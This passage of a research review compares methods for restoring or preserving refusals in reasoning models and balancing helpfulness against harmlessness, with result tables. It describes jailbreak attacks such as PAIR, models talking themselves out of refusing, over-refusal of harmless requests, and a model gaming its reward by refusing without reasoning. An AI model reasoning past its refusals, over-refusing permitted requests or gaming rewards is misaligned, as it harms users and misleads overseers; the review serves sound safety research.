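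Their repair method, SafeReAct, gives stronger evidence. It uses LoRA to push the model's internal activity on harmful requests toward that of the version without the reasoning parts, prompted with a safety reminder. It also trains the model to keep its internal activity on reasoning problems unchanged. The training uses no written refusals and takes 300 steps on one GPU.

| Model | Harmful-response rate, JailbreakBench (%) | School mathematics (%) | MATH500 (%) |
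|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 33 → 0 | 88 → 87 | 81 → 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 45 → 1 | 92 → 91 | 83 → 81 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43 → 0 | 93 → 91 | 78 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 23 → 0 | 94 → 94 | 85 → 84 |

The repaired models refused no more than 4% of harmless requests. The method also worked on a medical model, whose harmful-response rate fell from 66% to 6% while its score on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. So the tradeoff between reasoning and refusing that appeared with safety reminders was largely avoidable.

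It is less certain that these were the models' original refusals. Li and colleagues note that the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models didn't start from safety-trained models. Their refusals may have come from pretraining or from the teacher's answers. OpenThinker 7B is a better example because it started from a safety-trained chat model, but the experiment that removed reasoning parts covered only the DeepSeek-R1 models. Also, when a repair succeeds, we can't fully tell whether it revived an old behaviour or quickly taught a new one.

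Reasoning traces also suggest that some safety knowledge survives. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied s1.1 7B, which had been trained on harmless mathematics. Given a harmful request, the model first identified the harm, but later in its trace it reasoned that the request was less harmful, and then complied. After the training, the model could still detect harm but was more likely to reason its way out of refusing.

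### Whether capability is the cause

Across training methods, models that gained more capability did not consistently lose more safety, which is evidence against better reasoning itself being the cause. DeepScaleR improved greatly on AIME during its reinforcement learning with little further loss of safety, whereas s1.1 1.5B became much less safe and got worse at mathematics. SafeReAct restored refusals in models while preserving almost all of their reasoning ability, so a network of the same size can both reason well and refuse harmful requests.

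These losses seem to come mainly from training interference. Underinvestment in safety probably contributed too, since Li and colleagues suggest that the developers focused on reasoning and neglected safety, and a short repair removed most of the damage on plain requests.

Capability could still contribute indirectly. A model that writes longer traces has more chances to reason its way into complying, as s1.1 7B did, and the highest mathematics scores in Cho and colleagues' study came with large losses of safety. A fairer comparison would use RLVR to bring Qwen2.5 32B Instruct up to OpenThinker's 93.2% on MATH500, then test both models on the same jailbreaks. The training method would be the more likely cause if their attack success rates differed widely, but if both had become equally easy to jailbreak, the evidence that capability gains reduce robustness would be much stronger.

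## Experiments: restoring safety and its cost in capability

A developer whose reasoning model has started to answer harmful requests can train it to refuse again. If this training always made the model worse at reasoning, the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability would be hard to escape. Researchers were already measuring how much safety training reduced models' capabilities before reasoning models existed.

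### Early measurements

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF, without making people like the model's answers less. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found that model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the parameters from before and after RLHF, best balanced alignment and capability.

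Sun and colleagues later tried similar remedies while training two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO. One variant mixed in 10,000 general instruction examples, another averaged the old and new parameters, and a third used their own method, gradient projection. This method removes the part of each safety update that overlaps with general capability. Higher scores are better in both tests.

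| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongReject | Llama: instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B: StrongReject | Qwen: instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| With general data | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| With averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

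Averaging kept 62% of Llama's safety gain and 22% of its loss in instruction following. On Qwen, it kept 56% of the gain and 31% of the loss. Mixing in general data did worse, keeping 44% of the gain and 34% of the loss on Llama, and 56% of the gain and 60% of the loss on Qwen. With this method, Llama scored 17.6 on WildChat, another safety test, barely above the 15.8 it scored before any safety training. Both older methods therefore recovered capability partly by giving up safety. Gradient projection avoided this on Qwen but not entirely on Llama.

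### The Safety Tax study

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability reasoning models lose when safety is restored. Their main test model was s1.1 32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen's 32B chat model on reasoning traces. Huang and colleagues then used SFT to train all its parameters for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples.

The researchers compared two kinds of examples. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, pairs harmful questions with a fixed, short thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain's refusals come with long reasoning traces from a large DeepSeek model. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 plainly worded harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers. They measured reasoning with two sets of math problems and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

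| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they erased all the gains from reasoning training and left the model worse at these tests than the chat model it came from. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but left the model almost twice as likely to give harmful answers as the original chat model.

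Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in two other reasoning models made from the same chat model. One result doesn't look like a trade-off, though, because the model lost capability without becoming safer. When they trained LIMO 32B on the reasoned refusals, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful-response rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

None of these tests used a jailbreak, and some of the questions may have been fairly harmless. For example, Huang and colleagues present a request for the f-word in Spanish as harmful.

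### Why the loss may be avoidable

*Safety Tax* describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but only for a pipeline that trains reasoning first and safety second. Several choices in that pipeline could explain how much capability is lost.

Huang and colleagues based their pipeline on a simplified version of DeepSeek-R1's. Their final stage was safety training on safety data alone, so it did not reward the model for solving mathematics problems. DeepSeek's final stage, by contrast, used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning.

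The training data was also unlike the model's own writing. Training on the same short thought for five epochs may have taught the model to reason less in general. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain did much less damage to a distilled DeepSeek model, whose GPQA score fell by only 1 point, and suggested that safety data closer to a model's own style might do less damage. But SafeChain made that model only slightly safer, lowering its harmful-response rate from 50.7% to 42.1%.

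The learning rate was another likely cause. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried four learning rates on a 7B reasoning model and found that 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. At ten times that rate, the rate Huang and colleagues used, the model was markedly worse at reasoning and also less safe, so that setting can't be on the Pareto frontier.

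In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also used DirectRefusal, but with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Average reasoning accuracy changed by −4.7 to +1.9 points across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, compared with −30.9 points for s1.1 32B. However, the models also gained less safety. Much of the harm shifted from reasoning to over-refusal, with the models refusing between 8% and 84% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

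### Changing the recipe

Later studies changed the data, the training signal or the weight updates. Lee and colleagues had each model write its own safety examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had the model rewrite existing ones. Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning in the examples. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used a reward instead of example answers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several rewards with gradient projection.

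The table shows results before and after safety training. The studies used different tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In PAIR, an attacking language model keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the target model's answers. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

| Recipe | Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Capability score | Attack in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
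| Self-written examples | Qwen3 4B | 43.0 → 7.5 | 74.5 → 77.2 | WildJailbreak |
| Self-written examples | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 49.7 → 21.2 | 67.7 → 67.6 | WildJailbreak |
| Short refusals, original wording | s1.1 7B | 51.2 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 18.5 | WildJailbreak |
| Short refusals, rewritten by the model | s1.1 7B | 51.2 → 8.8 | 57.8 → 48.7 | WildJailbreak |
| Refusals with template reasoning | Average of four models | 76.0 → 7.0 | 64.8 → 64.1 | PAIR |
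| Reinforcement learning with a safety reward | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 74 → 34 | 54.5 → 55.9 | None |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 51.4 → 0.0 | 65.5 → 64.8 | PAIR |
| SFT with gradient projection | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 82 → 26 | 64.3 → 63.0 | Optimised text |

Apart from the two rows of short refusals, no recipe lowered the capability score by more than 1.3 points. Most of these safety gains also held up under some kind of attack, which the original Safety Tax study didn't test. The large loss in that study therefore came mostly from its recipe. Whether these recipes have other drawbacks depends on how they work and what the researchers measured.

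### Examples in the model's own words

Lee and colleagues based their method, ThinkSafe, on the idea that a model that answers harmful requests may still be able to refuse them. Before each harmful request, they add an instruction stating that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. The model generates a reasoning trace and a refusal, and a safety classifier discards any unsafe responses. They then train the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. For harmless requests, they train it on its own normal answers.

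A short calculation shows why this should disturb the model less. Let p be the model's original distribution of answers to a request, and α the share of those answers that the classifier accepts as safe. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the safe answers alone. For any set of safe training answers with distribution r:

KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe. It is about 1.6 if 20% of the model's original answers are safe. The second term is zero only if the training answers match the model's own safe answers. If training instead uses a single answer from another model, and that answer makes up 1% of the original model's safe answers, the second term is log 100, or about 4.6.

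ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum on harmful requests, because the added instruction changes how the model refuses. But the instruction is necessary in practice. When Lee and colleagues collected safe answers without it, Qwen3 8B became no safer, because most of the requests they kept were ones the model already handled well.

Matching the model's style seems to matter more than using a teacher of the right size. Lee and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and a distilled 1.5B DeepSeek model, on each other's self-written data. Qwen's reasoning score fell 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek model's data, but only 0.5 points after training on its own. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's outputs.

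Across all seven models, ThinkSafe changed the average reasoning score by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. The increases probably don't mean that safety training improves reasoning. On Qwen3 8B, every method Lee and colleagues tested, including DirectRefusal, raised the GPQA score by at least 7 points. The original model may have lost points for an unrelated reason, such as the format of its answers.

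Xie and colleagues tested the same explanation by keeping the safety data's content and changing only its style. They had s1.1 7B rewrite the reasoning and refusals from three existing datasets in its own words. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text.

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, but the model also gave unsafe answers to more jailbreak prompts. Training on a rewritten version of the R1-ACT dataset gave an average accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 21.1% for the original, with the same average safety score. Rewriting a third dataset, STAR-1, raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%. The model's accuracy was 57.8% before training, so a mismatch in style explains much of the loss but not all of it.

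Some of the remaining loss may come from how the test is scored. Xie and colleagues measured 19.2% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whereas Cho and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same model. Such a large difference suggests that the score depends partly on whether a model gives its answer in the expected format. Safety training could disrupt that format without damaging the model's reasoning.

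### Rewards instead of examples

In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own answers. Jia and colleagues used the prompts from STAR-1 but replaced its example answers with scores from a reward model, so they could compare reinforcement learning directly with SFT on the same prompts.

| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | Share of harmful requests refused (%) | GPQA (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
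|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same prompts | 66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on all three measures, but SFT also did little harm to capability. Jia and colleagues had run SFT at the lower learning rate that Zhang and colleagues found best. Other SFT datasets did more harm, and one lowered the AIME score by almost 7 points. On Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning improved safety more than SFT, but lowered the GPQA score by 1.2 points, while SFT raised it slightly.

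Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model explore fewer ways of solving a problem. They measured how uncertain the model was after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. On AIME problems, uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. But the SFT model scored slightly higher on those problems than the original, so the lower uncertainty doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. The study had no test for over-refusal and no targeted jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the model became more robust or just refused more often.

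Reinforcement learning can take much longer. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3 0.6B with reinforcement learning that used GRPO and a safety reward. GRPO took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3, including the time to generate its data. ThinkSafe made the model safer, but GRPO scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning. Adding a KL penalty on harmless requests to ThinkSafe improved safety further and reduced the reasoning gap to 0.2 points, and it took less than half an hour more. The original ThinkSafe was therefore not on the frontier, since safety and reasoning could both be improved at once.

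### Editing the updates

SAVeR² begins with a short round of SFT on 100 harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for recognising harm in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, acting consistently with its reasoning, and giving useful alternatives when it refuses. The same updates also train the model on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems.

The method also checks whether the two goals conflict at each step. Let gₛ be the gradient of the safety error and gᵣ the gradient of the reasoning error. A negative inner product means that a step towards safety would make reasoning worse. In that case, SAVeR² replaces the safety gradient with:

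new gₛ = gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) · gᵣ

If gᵣ is (1, 0) and gₛ is (−1, 2), their inner product is −1, so the new safety gradient is (0, 2). A small step along it still improves safety but, to a first approximation, leaves reasoning unchanged. When the inner product is positive, the method keeps the whole safety gradient. Sun and colleagues' older method removes the overlap in both cases, so it also discards safety updates that would have improved general capability.

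Sun, Liu and colleagues write that projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their proof bounds the loss by a sum of second-order terms, which are small when the training steps are small but aren't zero. In the experiments, projection had only a modest effect. Removing it from the 7B model's training lowered the model's score from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Removing the reasoning problems lowered the coding score further, to 30.1%.

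The full method still left the coding score 6 points below the original model's 39.8%, and small gains on other tests offset less than half of that loss in the average score. The 14B model instead improved slightly in both coding and average capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a test of plain harmful requests, its share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

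Over-refusal was a bigger problem. The 7B model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests, but it refused 47.7% after SAVeR² without harmless lookalikes in its training data. The near-perfect safety scores appear to come from this version, since they match its scores. Adding harmless lookalikes lowered over-refusal to 22.3%, and average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

The older projection method also made Qwen2.5 7B more resistant than ordinary DPO did to an attack that searches for text to make a model comply. The attack succeeded 54% of the time after ordinary DPO and 24% after DPO with projection. Sun and colleagues describe this experiment as an initial stress test and call for tests with attacks that adapt to the defence.

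### Reasoning about safety rules

Another approach tries to use reasoning as a defence. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its method, and offer an open recipe called TARS.

TARS starts with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. A light round of SFT teaches it to write reasoning traces about harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning then uses 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some harmless and some that only sound harmful. For harmful prompts, a moderation system scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. If the highest score is h, the reward is:

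reward = 1 if h < 0.1, otherwise 1 − h

For harmless prompts, a different reward model scores how well the answer completes the task. In both cases, a response without reasoning gets no reward.

The harmless prompts are essential. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became very short, and the model refused harmless questions too. It had learned to get the full reward by refusing without thinking. This is further evidence that training only on safety data can reduce a model's reasoning ability.

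Kim and colleagues tested TARS with four attacks, including PAIR and methods that use access to the model's parameters. They report that TARS balanced safety and helpfulness better than models trained without reasoning, and better than an 8B model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by having the model write a hidden summary of the answer it would give, then check that summary against safety policies before deciding whether to answer. A jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request more easily than it can disguise harmful content in the answer, such as instructions for making a bomb. They report that the method resists jailbreaks better than 13 other defences, maintains general reasoning and reduces over-refusal. But the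 summary can itself contain harmful information, so the method is only safe if users can't see it.

Safety may not need much reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained four reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on refusals with different kinds of reasoning. Each training set had 1,000 safety examples that used handwritten jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless requests. This table averages their results across the four models.

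| Reasoning before the refusals | Attack success rate, PAIR (%) | Reasoning score | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 76.0 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| None | 38.5 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 63.0 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to consider safety | 26.0 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, also told not to waver | 13.0 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 13.5 | 63.7 | 6.9 |
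| A checklist of harm categories | 7.0 | 64.1 | 9.4 |

Refusals without reasoning lowered the reasoning score by almost 9 points, mainly because of large losses in two models, including Qwen3 14B, which fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on coding. With a short checklist, most of the loss disappeared and the models resisted attacks much better, so long reasoning was unnecessary. The results also varied by model. The recipe with an instruction to DeepSeek-R1 not to waver lowered Llama 8B's score by more than 5 points but had almost no effect on two of the other models.

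As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, testing Qwen3 14B only on plain requests would have missed its weakness to jailbreaks. Before safety training, it gave harmful answers to only 4% of plain requests, but PAIR attacks succeeded 92% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness of DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful request but then considers whether to play along with the jailbreak's harmless-looking parts, such as a fictional character. A safety filter missed these examples because they ended in refusals. Removing every other risky pattern from the data didn't change the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%. This improvement came from changing the data and didn't require making the models less capable.

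### Protecting refusals during later training

A developer can try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) borrowed several methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training, then trained it on mathematics, code or sentiment analysis while trying to preserve its refusals. The harmful-response rates in the table are for plain requests.

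| Method | Harmful-response rate after mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | Harmful-response rate after code (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Replay of safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Matching the safe model's internal states | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Protecting parameters important for safety | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
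| Merging models after training | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

Dark experience replay stores a few hundred safety examples with the safe model's original outputs, and trains the new model to produce similar outputs. Gradient projection uses the same formula as SAVeR² with the roles reversed, so it changes the task's updates when they would harm safety.

On code, projection preserved nearly all refusals and scored the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods also tied on sentiment analysis, at 95.4%. On mathematics, projection scored 2.2 points lower, a difference of 11 problems out of 500. So on at least two of the three tasks, the model could learn as much as with ordinary fine-tuning without losing its refusals.

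Projection worked less well when 10% of the training examples contained harmful answers. After mathematics training, the harmful-response rate rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for replay. With such data, the task and safety examples give different answers to similar requests, so part of the conflict is between the training goals themselves. Replay suits this case better because it keeps training the model on the safe answers.

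Preserving refusals this way can also cause over-refusal. In the same experiment, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Matching internal states, which used no stored safety examples, was nearly as safe and kept over-refusal to 3.0%. But when the share of harmful examples doubled to 20%, its harmful-response rate rose to 55.6%.

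### How much safety data is enough

If under-investment explains a loss of safety, adding safety data should help, at least up to a point. In these experiments, adding more stops helping after a relatively small amount.

| Study | Amounts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues, replay with some harmful training data | 50, 150 and 250 safety examples | Harmful-response rate of 3.5%, 2.4% and 2.3% |
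| Cao and colleagues, checking a draft answer | 500 and about 80,000 examples | Comparable performance |
| Zhang and colleagues, a 7B reasoning model | 100 to 2,000 safety examples | Far fewer successful attacks with 1,000 than with 100, and stable reasoning |

Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples could activate refusals in their reasoning model. They conclude that safety training may mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why the benefit levels off so quickly. Teaching a model to resist jailbreaks seems to take somewhat more data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which included PAIR, 100 examples weren't enough.

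The quality of the data determines where the benefit levels off. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 safety examples, yet PAIR succeeded 63% of the time when the examples used DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning and 7% when they used the checklist. Poor data can even make a model less safe. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on SafeChain, its harmful-response rate on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. A developer who kept adding such examples might wrongly conclude that no amount of safety data would help.

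Over-refusal increased slightly as Zhang and colleagues added safety examples, but it depended much more on whether the training data also included harmless requests. Without any, their 7B model refused up to 54.7% of harmless test requests, and attacks succeeded only 1.3% to 2.0% of the time. With 100 harmless requests added, over-refusal fell to between 6.7% and 12.0%, and attack success rose to between 4.0% and 7.3%. SAVeR² showed the same trade-off, with over-refusal falling 25 points and safety falling about 3 points. Both studies compared only one amount of harmless data with none, so more or better examples might reduce over-refusal without making the models easier to attack.

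## Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

The methods in the last section add refusals to a capable model, or protect existing refusals while the model learns something else. A developer can also reward helpfulness and harmlessness in the same training run. Helpfulness is how well an answer meets the user's request, and harmlessness is how well it avoids unsafe content. Both are ratings of answers, so neither directly measures capability or jailbreak robustness.

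### From ratings to a frontier

Ordinary RLHF uses one reward model for everything people want from an answer. Multi-objective RLHF uses several, and with two goals it works like this:

1. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one. In a separate comparison, they pick the more harmless one.
2. The developer trains one reward model on the helpfulness choices and another on the harmlessness choices.
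3. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains the language model to maximise:

   w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness − β · KL(model, starting model)

4. The developer repeats the training with other weights and plots each model's average scores. The best points form a frontier.

The KL penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward models.

Suppose a harmful prompt has two possible answers. Complying scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and refusing scores the reverse. The starting model does each half the time, and β is 0.2. Under the reweighting formula in Cho and colleagues' theory of safety drift, the trained model complies 5% of the time when the weight on helpfulness, w, is 0.2, 27% when w is 0.4, 73% when w is 0.6, and 95% when w is 0.8. The average scores lie on a straight line because any gain in helpfulness on this prompt is an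 equal loss of harmlessness.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, ran such a sweep on Llama 2 7B. Eleven weights required eleven training runs and 102 GPU hours. Their method, MAESTRO, took 9 hours. It trains a single model that takes the weights from its prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), and it concentrates training on the weights for which the model currently performs worst.

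When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed deer, ducks and other game if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. MAESTRO's frontier matched or beat the one from the eleven separate models, so even a full sweep doesn't necessarily find the best possible trade-off.

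### What a weighted sum can miss

Take three invented models:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with w = 0.5 | Sum with w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No model here beats another on both goals, so if these are the only options, all three are on the frontier. But C never has the highest weighted sum, because either A or B scores at least 5 whatever the weight. The frontier bends inwards at C (it is "non-convex"). Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParetoHqD* that a weighted sum on such a frontier selects only the endpoints. A developer who tried a range of weights might therefore conclude that no balanced model exists.

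However, a system that flipped a coin between A and B for each request would average 5 on both goals, which beats C. Lee and colleagues note that if models can mix behaviours in this way, the frontier of average scores has no inward bends, which are the parts a weighted sum would miss. But the averages would hide the fact that the system would answer a random half of all dangerous requests.

Even on a well-behaved frontier, evenly spaced weights can produce models that are unevenly spaced along it. In the harmful-prompt example, moving w from 0 to 0.2 raises compliance by 4 points, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 raises compliance by 46 points.

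### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023) was an influential early alternative. It replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. One model scores helpfulness, and a "cost model" scores harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ d

To enforce the limit d, training maximises:

helpfulness − λ · (cost − d)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose d is 0, one answer has helpfulness 5 and cost 2, and a safer answer has helpfulness 3 and cost −1. With λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher, 4 to 3.5. If λ rises to 1, the safer answer scores higher, 4 to 3.

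The developer no longer has to guess the right weight, but a few answers can be very harmful even when average harm stays within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint. Training also pushes the model less towards safety once it meets the limit, which may explain a poor result for Safe RLHF in a later comparison.

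### Newer algorithms

That comparison comes from *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their method, GAPO, combines the gradients of the two goals instead of fixing the weights on the rewards in advance. It builds on an older algorithm, MGDA, which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small step along that average improves the model on both goals unless the average is zero, in which case no small step can improve both, although a better model might still exist further away.

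MGDA improves every goal at the same rate, which wastes training on goals with little left to gain. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (0, 1). MGDA's direction is about (0.24, 0.94), and each goal improves at a rate of 0.94. GAPO first rescales each gradient to length 1, so its direction is (0.5, 0.5). Helpfulness then improves at a rate of 2 and harmlessness at 0.5, so the goal with the steeper gradient gains more.

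Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
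| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |

GAPO beat MGDA and Safe RLHF on both goals, so neither of those methods had reached the true frontier. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to Safe RLHF's limit, so λ fell quickly and training neglected harmlessness. They also tested a version of GAPO that lets users weight the two goals. It mostly beat the weighted sum when the weights were fairly balanced, but did slightly worse at the ends of the frontier, where the weights strongly favoured one goal.

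On a second test set, HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness on separate groups of prompts. GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness, compared with 9.44 for the model trained on helpfulness alone, and was also far more harmless. This result fits the idea that the two goals conflict mainly when both scores apply to the same answer, though helpfulness-only training may instead have transferred badly to the new prompts.

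*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids comparing gradients with billions of entries, which takes a lot of computation. PAMA instead compares an answer's "advantages", meaning how much better it scored on each goal than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero and then uses the smallest. An answer with advantages of 3 and 1 counts as 1, and an answer with 3 and −1 counts as 0. The model therefore learns only from answers that scored better than expected on every goal.

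PAMA clearly beat a weighted sum at training GPT-2, a small older model, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. The evidence on safety is weaker. With Llama 2 7B, He and Maghsudi paired harmlessness with response length, not helpfulness. Compared with the weighted sum, PAMA raised the harmlessness score from −0.13 to 0.44 but lowered the length score from 5.35 to 3.14. This could reflect a different balance between the two goals rather than a better trade-off, and the result comes from a single training run.

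Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that methods like MGDA and GAPO can get stuck because they avoid any step that makes one goal worse. Their method, PLC, tolerates a temporary loss on one goal if the others gain enough. It multiplies the penalty for the losing goal by:

m = 2 · σ(−gain on the other goals / τ)

With no gain, m is 1 and the full penalty applies. As the gain grows, m approaches zero. If an answer has a helpfulness advantage of 2 and a harmlessness advantage of −1, an ordinary weighted sum with equal weights gives 0.5. With τ = 0.05, a value that did well in a test on humour and helpfulness, PLC removes nearly all of the penalty for harm and gives 1. Tan and colleagues describe this as consensus among the goals, but with only two goals the consensus is just the other goal. PLC reduces the penalty for lost helpfulness in the same way when an answer is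 safer than expected.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B with equal weights. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the reward models were the kind used in training. The paper appears to have swapped the labels on the two single-goal models, so each row here is labeled with the goal on which the model's reward score was higher.

| Training | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Reward model: helpful | Reward model: harmless |
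|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

PLC scored higher than GAPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness with both kinds of scorer, which suggests that it improves the trade-off between them. Tan and colleagues report how much scores varied between test answers but not between repeated training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

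The size of the remaining trade-off depends on the scorer. The reward models scored PLC as much less harmless than the model trained for harmlessness alone. The judge scored PLC as more harmless than that model and almost as helpful as the one trained only for helpfulness.

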